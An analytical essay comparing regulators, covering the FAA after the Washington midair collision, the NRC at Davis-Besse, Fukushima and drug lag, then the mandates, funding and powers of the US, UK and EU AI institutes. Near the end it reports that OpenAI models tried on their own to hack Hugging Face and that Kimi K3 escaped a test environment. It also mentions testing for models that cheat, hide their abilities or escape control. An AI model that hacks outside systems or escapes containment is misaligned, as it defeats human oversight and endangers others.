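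The FAA could have found the 75-foot gap without statistics. Its rules called for a yearly review of helicopter charts, but it could not produce a record of any such review for Washington.

### Warnings that nobody had to answer

Controllers at the airport had recognised the danger long before. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided at about the same place. A group of controllers proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway and away from the runway. Members told investigators they raised the idea again in later years. None recalled a formal response, though one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no documents recording the proposals or any reply.

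The group later asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the site of the 2025 collision. The charting office refused because its specifications used that term only for places on the ground.

The FAA's automated risk tool also produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them one at a time, mainly to check whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near mid-air collision. The agency had no standard definition of when aircraft were too close, so no number of encounters could trigger a wider review. The problem with the compulsory reports was their volume, since controllers had filed 172,518 for the area and only 90 were relevant.

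Fear may have played some part. Jana Price, an NTSB safety specialist, said that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026). One air traffic safety specialist refused to speak to investigators until she had retired. But Homendy, the board's chairwoman, also testified in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that controllers at the airport felt comfortable using the confidential reporting system. They had filed about 40 reports a year. At this airport, the FAA's handling of reports was a bigger problem than a shortage of them.

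Airlines and the army could also have noticed more. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, had no access to the radar data on close encounters. The army did not take part in the shared data programme or routinely use the data the FAA published. Helicopter operators often didn't know when they had set off a collision warning in an airliner. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

On 27 January 2026 the NTSB put the FAA's decisions first in its finding of probable cause for the collision between a PSA Airlines jet and an army helicopter. The FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, failed to review the route and the available data regularly, and failed to act on recommendations. The board also found fault with the air traffic system because it relied heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700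 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists other causes, including the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload in the control tower and the army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors.

### What the FAA has changed

The FAA closed the dangerous part of Route 4 on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision and three days after the NTSB urgently recommended restricting it. Controllers had been seeking this since 2013. The FAA's *Timeline of actions for DCA Midair Anniversary* also lists an end to visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes within five miles of the airport, and new agreements requiring military aircraft to broadcast their position. In January 2026 the US Department of Transportation announced a rule to make the helicopter restrictions permanent.

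An order the FAA issued in March 2026 is better evidence that it has begun to learn from near misses. WDEF's *FAA mandates radar separation for helicopters and planes* reports that the agency told controllers at more than 150 busy airports to use radar to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart. OPB's *FAA tightens safety rules for helicopters and planes around major airports* (2026) reports that the FAA cited recent near misses, and that its own data analysis had found that relying on pilots' eyesight was not safe enough in heavy traffic. This time the agency applied the lesson to airports that had not had a collision. Still, it acted only after 67 people had died, when close encounters with helicopters were already in the news.

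The FAA has also announced a single agency-wide safety management system to replace the separate ones in its branches. The NTSB wants more than this reorganisation, and its 33 recommendations to the FAA include an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of where they happen, and prompt notice to everyone involved in one. Pilots, airlines and journalists could then use the database to spot a pattern even if the FAA missed it.

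The receivers have taken longer. At the hearings after the collision, an FAA official said the agency now supported requiring them in the airspace where aircraft must broadcast their position. The House and Senate passed competing bills, and in July 2026 the NTSB was still urging them to agree on one (Ryan, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, 2026). The head of the largest airline pilots' union said Congress had to act because the FAA had not (Funk, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026). On 7 December negotiators announced a final text, which both chambers still had to pass. It would require the receivers, narrow the military's exemption from broadcasting and order safety reviews of helicopter routes across the country, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026).

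## Deference and excess caution in quiet decades

A regulator can survive for decades while doing its job badly. It may defer to the companies it oversees, accepting their assurances about a hazard because acting on it would cost them money. It may also be too cautious, demanding so much proof that useful products arrive late or never. Critics have accused the NRC of both deference and excess caution.

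### Seven more weeks at Davis-Besse

The water that cools a reactor like the one at Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle cracks, the water can leak out and corrode the lid's carbon steel. The NRC had known about this kind of corrosion since at least 1979 but had come to give it less attention, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. In 1999 the NRC closed the office that studied operating experience across the industry, hoping to become more efficient. In 2000 it dropped its inspection procedure for corrosion control, which inspectors had rarely used because other work took priority.

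The NRC's inspector at the plant knew that acid had built up on the lid and clogged air monitors, but did not realise what this could mean. The agency also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer", so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles in a reactor lid. A crack like that could let a nozzle shoot out and cooling water escape through the hole. In August the NRC asked the owners of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, one of the owners, wanted to wait until it stopped its reactor for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

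NRC staff judged in September that waiting would not meet four of the agency's five safety principles. They could not be sure the plant would have enough backup protection, adequate safety margins, proper monitoring or a low enough risk of core damage. In November they sent the commissioners a draft order that, according to an NRC memo, would require the plant to shut down by the end of the year.

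Then the NRC asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day the company offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler, and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing", though staff thought the operator would help. The agency accepted within days and learned afterwards that the operator would also have other duties.

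The NRC's risk estimate combined two numbers. It put the yearly chance of a cracked nozzle causing a serious leak at 0.02, and took from FirstEnergy a figure of 0.0027 for the chance that such a leak would damage the core:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year.

Under its guidance, the NRC would generally refuse a licence change that raised risk by more than ten in a million a year. It calculated a risk of about five in a million for the seven-week extension alone, ten times the level its guidance suggested for temporary exceptions. Officials told GAO that the extension was short and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. The calculation also left out corrosion. The NRC later estimated the damaged reactor's risk at about six in a thousand, more than 100 times the yearly figure it had used in 2001.

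FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in February and found the hole on 7 March. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water at that spot, and it had started to bulge and crack.

### Did money drive the decision?

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that they seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. At Davis-Besse they could get that proof only by shutting the plant down and inspecting it. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, at Peach Bottom in 1987.

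The commission's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected both findings on behalf of all the commissioners. He argued that the expert staff had unanimously agreed the extra weeks posed no significant safety concern, that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, and that nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion. He accepted that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner. They took a year to send FirstEnergy an explanation and kept no record of some key meetings, so GAO found nothing in the files to confirm or refute the financial motive.

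FirstEnergy admitted in 2006 that its employees had knowingly made false statements to persuade the NRC that the plant could run past December, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

Meserve's defence is reasonable on the cracks but weaker on corrosion, because French regulators had already dealt with the problem and NRC staff had concluded in a 1994 internal memo that leaks could corrode the lid. The hole had probably been growing for several years, so the seven weeks mattered less than the earlier decisions to stop looking.

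Afterwards, the NRC required more thorough inspections and trained its inspectors to recognise acid damage. But it rejected GAO's advice to write guidance for shutdown decisions and to look for early signs that a plant's management was neglecting safety. It said it already had enough guidance, and that judging management would come too close to running the plants. In its formal reply, the NRC complained that GAO's draft lacked balance (NRC, 2004).

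### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the ministry's promotional and regulatory jobs, and the agency relied heavily on the power companies for technical knowledge. The United States had separated promotion from regulation in 1975.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which stood about 10 metres above the sea. It knocked out most of the plant's emergency power, and three reactors melted down. The following year a parliamentary inquiry led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the disaster man-made. The regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all its electricity. The regulator also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but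 did not order it to act. Earlier, a separate government safety commission had asked power companies to help write the justification for not planning for a long power cut.

The inquiry blamed collusion between regulators and companies, which had led to "regulatory capture", according to Eco-Business' *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds*. Housing the regulator in that ministry made this more likely. But the NRC had been independent for more than 25 years when it let Davis-Besse keep running, so separation alone does not prevent deference.

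In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both the ministry's agency and the safety commission. It has five commissioners, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority required every plant to reassess its earthquake and tsunami risks before restarting. By the end of 2024, 14 of Japan's 54 pre-accident reactors had restarted, and the authority had for the first time refused a reactor permission to restart, because of a possible active fault beneath it. Lawsuits and local opposition caused some of the delay.

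Japan's long nuclear shutdown also caused deaths. Power companies burned more imported fuel, electricity prices rose, and people used less heating. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that the higher prices led to at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. This estimate depends on how strongly prices affect heating and heating affects deaths, so it is much less certain than a count of accident victims.

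### Who gets blamed for delay

When an approved product kills someone, journalists can interview the family and legislators can ask which official signed the approval, but nobody can name the people who died because electricity cost too much. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he could not find one congressional investigation of his agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings on its approvals had been too many to count.

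A simple calculation shows how far this can distort decisions. Suppose a product has a probability p of being dangerous. Approving a dangerous product does harm H, and refusing a safe one loses a benefit B. Refusal does more good on average only if

p > B / (B + H).

Now suppose officials take full blame for harm but only a fraction b of the blame for lost benefits. They will refuse whenever

p > bB / (bB + H).

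If the benefit of approving something safe equals the harm of approving something dangerous, refusal makes sense when the chance of danger is above 50%. If officials take full blame for harm but only a tenth of the blame for lost benefits, they will refuse when that chance is above about 9%.

At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the incentives favoured keeping the reactor running. A shutdown would have cost FirstEnergy money immediately, and the NRC would have had to defend a needless closure if the inspection had found nothing, whereas an accident within seven weeks was unlikely. In *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (1983), the lawyer Peter Huber described how regulators are strict with new products, whose benefits nobody yet enjoys, and lenient with old ones, whose owners will fight to keep them. The same agency can therefore be too cautious about new reactors and too deferential to the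 operators of ageing ones.

### The 1970s argument over drug lag

In the 1970s, researchers began to argue that the 1962 drug law, which made companies prove that their drugs worked, was keeping good medicines from Americans. The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that companies had introduced about 40 new active ingredients a year in the decade before the law and only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the size of the drug market to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly the whole drop to the law. By his estimate, patients lost far more from the lack of new drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones.

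William Wardell, a pharmacologist, named the problem "drug lag". Over roughly the same period, he counted nearly four times as many new medicines available only in Britain as available only in the United States.

Critics replied that drug launches had started falling before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain during the 1960s. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, the 1962 law and other factors specific to the United States account for the remaining halving. This is still a large effect, but much smaller than Peltzman's estimate.

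Counting launches also gives a useless drug the same weight as an effective one. When the FDA later reviewed products it had approved before 1962 on safety alone, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective.

One of Wardell's own examples shows how hard it is to measure the harm from regulatory caution. He argued that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s after it damaged patients' eyes, blinding some. Later trials found that similar drugs did prevent deaths after heart attacks. Americans probably suffered from getting this class of drugs late but benefited from never getting practolol.

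People harmed by regulatory delay can sometimes draw attention to their losses. In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and that month the agency issued quicker procedures for drugs treating life-threatening diseases. Unlike the activists, who knew which drugs they were waiting for, people living near a coal plant can't identify the reactors that delay kept from being built.

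### Did the NRC stop new reactors?

Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009, mostly by replacing coal. If the NRC's caution kept companies from building safe reactors, it probably led to more deaths from air pollution.

Licensing was slow. The NRC took nearly four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016. NRC staff finished their safety review in 2020, but the approval did not become final until 2023. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing the application.

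Jack Devanney, an engineer, argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that the rules also drove up the cost of construction. He particularly blames the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the legal limits. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what a company can afford. He argues that if nuclear power becomes more profitable, regulators can demand further dose reductions until the extra profit is gone.

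But many reactor projects failed for other reasons. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. Many of those cancellations came before Three Mile Island. The NRC licensed another 14 reactors between 2012 and 2018, but owners abandoned two in South Carolina in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and never started building ten others. NuScale's first planned customer, a group of western U.S. utilities, pulled out in 2023 after the expected price of the plant's electricity rose by more than half.

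A $500 million license application is small beside the overrun at Vogtle, where the total cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion and the project finished seven years late. The builders had started with an incomplete design, suppliers delivered faulty parts, and the main contractor went bankrupt. The NRC also contributed, because its 2009 rule on aircraft impacts forced a redesign of the reactor's outer building. Even so, a $500 million application could put a start-up out of business if it has nothing to sell until it gets approval.

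*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Regulation can add to soft costs, for example by requiring more paperwork and rework, so the study does not rule out NRC regulation as a cause. But its evidence makes it unlikely that faster licensing alone would make reactors cheap again.

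### A new mission and an 18-month deadline

Congress sided with the NRC's critics in 2024. The ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. The agency adopted a new statement in January 2025 that includes "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. Supporters considered the change overdue because the old mission gave officials no reason to consider the harm caused by delay. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that it would weaken safety oversight and push the NRC back towards promoting the industry it regulates, the conflict of interest that had led Congress to abolish its predecessor.

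President Trump went much further in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025. He blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from remote risks without regard to the harm done by its caution. The order required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider ALARA, and finish a wholesale revision of its rules by November 2026. Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving cause. The Supreme Court did not rule on removal power until a year later.

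The rewrite covers 47 regulations through 27 separate rulemakings, along with 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). One licensing proposal alone ran to 553 pages, as Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported. In October and November the NRC began to finalise some of the changes:

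- **Test data:** Companies can support an application with results from demonstration reactors run under the Energy Department or the military. They must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).
- **Hearings:** The NRC aims to resolve most disputes over licences in about a year and the simplest in six months.
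- **Outside experts:** The standing committee of reactor safety experts will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues. Its chairman supported the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

The most disputed proposal would remove ALARA and manage doses by fixed thresholds. In some cases, it would also allow workers' doses to be averaged over several years and let companies request higher dose limits for the public. The NRC says it would still provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" (Rowe, 2026, *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible*). Murray and Kaptur asked for the scientific basis and for evidence of how the change would affect workers. Fixed thresholds would answer Devanney's complaint about a standard with no stopping point, but companies would have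 less reason to avoid small doses, which may still carry a small risk.

### Faster permits, undecided builders

The new deadlines have produced faster decisions. In September 2026 the NRC allowed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, to build a small reactor at Clinch River. The review took 14 months, four fewer than planned, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). In November the NRC approved four gas-cooled reactors for Dow's chemical plant in Texas, on the 18-month schedule.

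These reviews are not directly comparable with Vogtle's because Vogtle's licence covered both building and operation, while the new permits cover only building. Each project needs another licence before it can load fuel. Clinch River was also a relatively easy case, since the site had an early permit from 2019 and the NRC is familiar with boiling-water reactors. The Texas design was a harder test of the schedule because it was the first the agency had approved with a pebble-bed core, in which the fuel comes in balls, and the first that can refuel while running.

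Dow praised the review but has not decided to build. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), it will first weigh "competitiveness, execution readiness, and capital affordability" and expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. The head of X-energy, which designed the reactor, credited the early permit partly to the NRC's work and partly to reforms Congress had required over the past six years. Some of the improvement therefore probably began before the executive order.

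Supporters can fairly say that the NRC has shown it can meet a deadline, but the speed of a permit doesn't indicate whether reviewers missed a flaw. A missed flaw may not appear until a reactor has run for years. The agency is also rewriting its rules while it reviews new designs and inspects old plants. Murray and Kaptur, who say they support efficient regulation, asked which inspections and reviews it had postponed or narrowed to make time for the rewriting.

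### Signs of trouble before an accident

The NRC kept its legal powers and fee income through the corrosion at Davis-Besse and more than three decades without approving a new power reactor for construction. An agency's survival therefore does not prove that it is doing anything useful. Accidents are too rare to reveal deference quickly, and counting them cannot reveal excess caution at all. Other records could give earlier warning of both problems.

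| What to track | Possible sign of deference | Possible sign of excess caution |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where managers overrule technical staff | Nearly all favour the company | Nearly all add delay or new demands |
| Decisions by foreign regulators on the same evidence | Others act on a hazard much earlier | Others approve much earlier, with no worse safety record |
| Known problems and pending applications | Hazards stay open while companies get extensions | Applications wait on the agency, not on the applicant |
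| Changes to rules | The agency drops rules without checking the effects | It almost never drops a rule, however little the rule achieves |
| Anonymous staff surveys | People fear raising a safety concern | People fear putting their name to an approval |

Several of these would have shown problems before the hole at Davis-Besse was discovered. France had acted on cracked nozzles years earlier, and the NRC had stopped using its own corrosion inspections. In a 2002 survey cited in Public Citizen's *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy’s License for Davis-Besse Reactor*, only 53% of NRC employees thought it was safe to speak up at the agency.

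None of these signs is conclusive. A foreign regulator may be wrong, and managers are sometimes right to overrule their staff. An agency could check by asking outside experts to re-examine a random sample of its decisions each year, including extensions, refusals and long delays as well as approvals. The experts would need proper records, which the NRC failed to keep in 2001.

Murray and Kaptur also asked what results would make the NRC restore a rule it had removed. The best time for the agency to set thresholds for restoring a rule is before removing it, with existing data on radiation doses and inspection findings as a baseline. Once people inside the agency defend the change and companies save money from it, bad results are easier to explain away.

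## What government AI institutes have to build on

As of December 2026, the American and British AI institutes have no law of their own, no fee income and no power to stop a company from releasing a system. They can examine unreleased models only because developers let them. The European Union's AI Office has a stronger legal position because it enforces binding rules on developers of general-purpose models.

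### Names and mandates

When the American institute dropped "Safety" from its name in June 2025, its purpose changed too. NIST (2025) described the renamed centre, CAISI, as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. CAISI has kept that role and its focus on security risks it can demonstrate in tests.

Much of the rest of CAISI's mandate concerns competition with other countries, above all China. According to NIST, CAISI compares American AI systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors and foreign influence in the adversaries' systems, and tracks international competition. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mix of duties, promoting an industry while checking its safety. The conflict is milder at CAISI because it does not regulate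 anyone. But if a foreign regulator ordered an American developer to fix a fault, the developer could ask CAISI for help resisting the order, even if CAISI's own tests had found the same fault.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. UK AISI still kept its research on loss of control. The international network that links these bodies also dropped "safety" from its name. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and since December 2025 its name has referred to measurement, evaluation and science.

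The new names may be easier to defend if the fear of catastrophe fades. They also give a minister less reason to protect work on misalignment in particular.

### Legal basis and the bills in Congress

The executive branch could close CAISSI without asking Congress, because NIST's statute does not protect a centre inside it.

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the bill that has advanced furthest. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

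The text put to the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would make the centre permanent in some ways and leave it exposed in others:

- **Powers:** The centre would stay inside NIST, under yet another name, with no regulatory or enforcement authority.
- **Access to the White House:** Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.
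- **Publication:** The director could publish evaluations but would not have to.
- **Company data:** The centre could not release what a developer gave it without the developer's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities.
- **Expiry:** The section creating the centre would end after five years.

The expiry date resembles the one for drug fees, which Congress also has to renew every five years. Drug companies press for renewal because they need the FDA's decisions. But no company would lose permission to sell anything if the AI centre lapsed, so its supporters would need another way to get legislators' attention.

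Two other proposals cover the same ground. In February, Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill that would authorise the centre to promote voluntary standards (Sen. Todd Young's office, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), is much broader. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the independent organisations that audit AI models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft lost most of its Democratic support because it would also override many state AI laws.

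UK AISI has no statute either. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister could merge or close it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's institute a legal basis. Singapore put its institute in a university, where researchers could keep working on related problems if the government lost interest, provided the university found other funding.

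The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal basis. The AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the European Commission duties that the office carries out, and removing them would require the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

### Money

For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the American centre up to $10 million, little more than the FDA charges to review two new drugs. Transformer reports that the centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. That brings this year's total to about $15 million, a third of which is temporary.

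UK AISI has about £66 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American allocation at one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much as the American one. The comparisons are consistent because ABC News leaves out the loan. American funding is $10 million without the loan and $15 million with it, so the two ratios imply British budgets of $80 million and almost $90 million.

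The House bill would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" in committee and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Transformer reported instead that a House rule against exceeding a spending ceiling stopped larger amounts before anyone formally proposed them. The committee's chairman said he supported more than $20 million. The broader draft would provide $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive, or an average of $100 million a year.

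That figure is a rough judgement, and Obernolte said nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needs. Britain's spending is a better guide, since UK AISI does similar work for a little less than $100 million. An American institute might need more because it would compete for staff with the AI companies in their home market.

Whatever amount Congress authorises, the centre will still need an appropriation each year.

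### Powers

American developers share their models with CAISSI under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer. In September the White House announced a voluntary safety accord with leading AI companies. At the announcement, the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By November the administration had not said how it would check that companies kept to the accord.

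The American government can restrict AI models, as it did in 2026 when the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that the centre's director was briefed on what the models could do, and that his staff seem to have tested one of them days before it went offline. Their results apparently had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers were fighting over. In drug regulation, reviewers' findings go to the agency that decides, but here the officials who did the testing were separate from those who had the power to act.

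The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026, widened that gap. It gave new work on frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, and told them to consult NIST among others. The work includes a classified process for assessing what models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Sen. Budd's office (2026).

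CAISI leads the unclassified testing. It also has a role in the administration's plans for testing models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). But a government that already has a classified test of the most dangerous abilities could decide it doesn't need an unclassified one.

In the EU, the same body can test a model and act on the result. Since August 2026 the Commission, through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how well the office's staff can use them against a company that disputes their findings.

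UK AISI has influence without such powers. According to Transformer, the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for several of their 2026 models list weaknesses found by UK AISI but none found by the American institute. UK AISI also advises British regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Developers evidently find its tests useful enough to keep giving it access, though they could withdraw that access.

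### Tests, publications and the reported halt

In the summer of 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, released two assessments of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. It assessed GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release and found its overall abilities similar to those of an American model released six months earlier (CAISI, 2026). In cyberattack skills the gap was about four months.

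UK AISI and CAISI took only a week to assess Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models tested, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the result provides little evidence about attacks on well-protected companies. It does show that a freely available model could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it initial access.

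UK AISI has run similar simulated attacks on other downloadable models, along with narrower tests at four levels of difficulty. These assessments resemble NIST's older services. They can help businesses choose a model and help officials judge how far China lags.

The American centre may no longer be able to publish its results. In June 2026 reports emerged that the administration had ordered it to stop publishing. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to allow publication where possible, arguing that open results help other researchers. Both assessments of Chinese models still came out in July, so the halt must have had exceptions or taken full effect later. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

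The centre's public testing has also narrowed. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in a letter to the commerce secretary that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI plan had required the centre to study both.

Joint testing gives an institute some protection, because one government cannot easily bury results that another also holds. Work elsewhere in NIST can also help. Its consortium has six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation, and their work does not depend on CAISI's permission to publish.

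### Staff and directors

UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, according to Transformer. It has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, or roughly $190,000. That is close to the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale, so salary limits alone probably don't explain why the American centre is so much smaller. The American centre also has too little money to hire many people, even at lower salaries.

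The House bill would let the centre pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns, a little under $300,000. Paying 15 people that much would cost about $4.4 million a year, nearly half the current appropriation but less than a quarter of the $20 million in the bill. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15, then withdrew that amendment too.

The centre's existing staff are well regarded. They include Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. But the centre lost two directors within four months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April before the White House had him removed, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Khanna cites reports that the White House forced out both men. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, has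 also been running the centre, which still had no permanent head in early November.

Burns's removal could do more harm than the vacancy it created. Few people outside the AI companies have worked on the most advanced models, so an institute has to recruit from those companies. Candidates may hesitate to join if they could lose the job within a week because of a previous employer.

### Independence from the White House

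In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters, citing The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

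Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings to please AI companies. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

An institute that cannot compel companies to act needs someone powerful to listen to it, which is an argument for staying close to political leaders. Britain's example gives this argument some support. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer counts such links among the institute's strengths.

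The difference is that UK AISI still publishes. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered CAISI's findings, but outsiders cannot check unless it publishes, and its critics and defenders currently have little to examine. When the Bureau of Standards came under political pressure over its battery tests in 1953, the National Academy of Sciences could examine the work and defend it.

### Work that depends on the misalignment rationale

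The concern behind the misalignment rationale remains. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Khanna recounts that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment the following month and reached the open internet.

Strong public concern about a danger does not by itself strengthen the office that studies it. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill would require the largest developers to accept independent evaluation and report serious incidents, according to a statement from its sponsors published by Capitol Releases. But in the same months the American centre lost its second director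 of the year and much of its public role.

Much of what the institutes do would still be useful if the concern weakened.

| Present work | Main bodies involved | If concern about misalignment faded |
|---|---|---|
| Testing skill at cyberattacks | CAISSI, UK AISI | Would continue, because criminals and hostile states can use the same models |
| Testing for help with biological or chemical weapons | CAISSI, UK AISI | Would continue for the same reason |
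| Assessing foreign models | Mainly CAISSI | Would continue while governments compete over AI |
| Test methods and voluntary standards | NIST, UK AISI, the international network | Would continue if developers and buyers used them |
| Detecting models that cheat or hide what they can do | CAISSI, UK AISI | Would partly continue, because cheating spoils other tests |
| Testing whether models could escape human control | UK AISI, EU AI Office | Would be at risk, though EU rules give it some protection |
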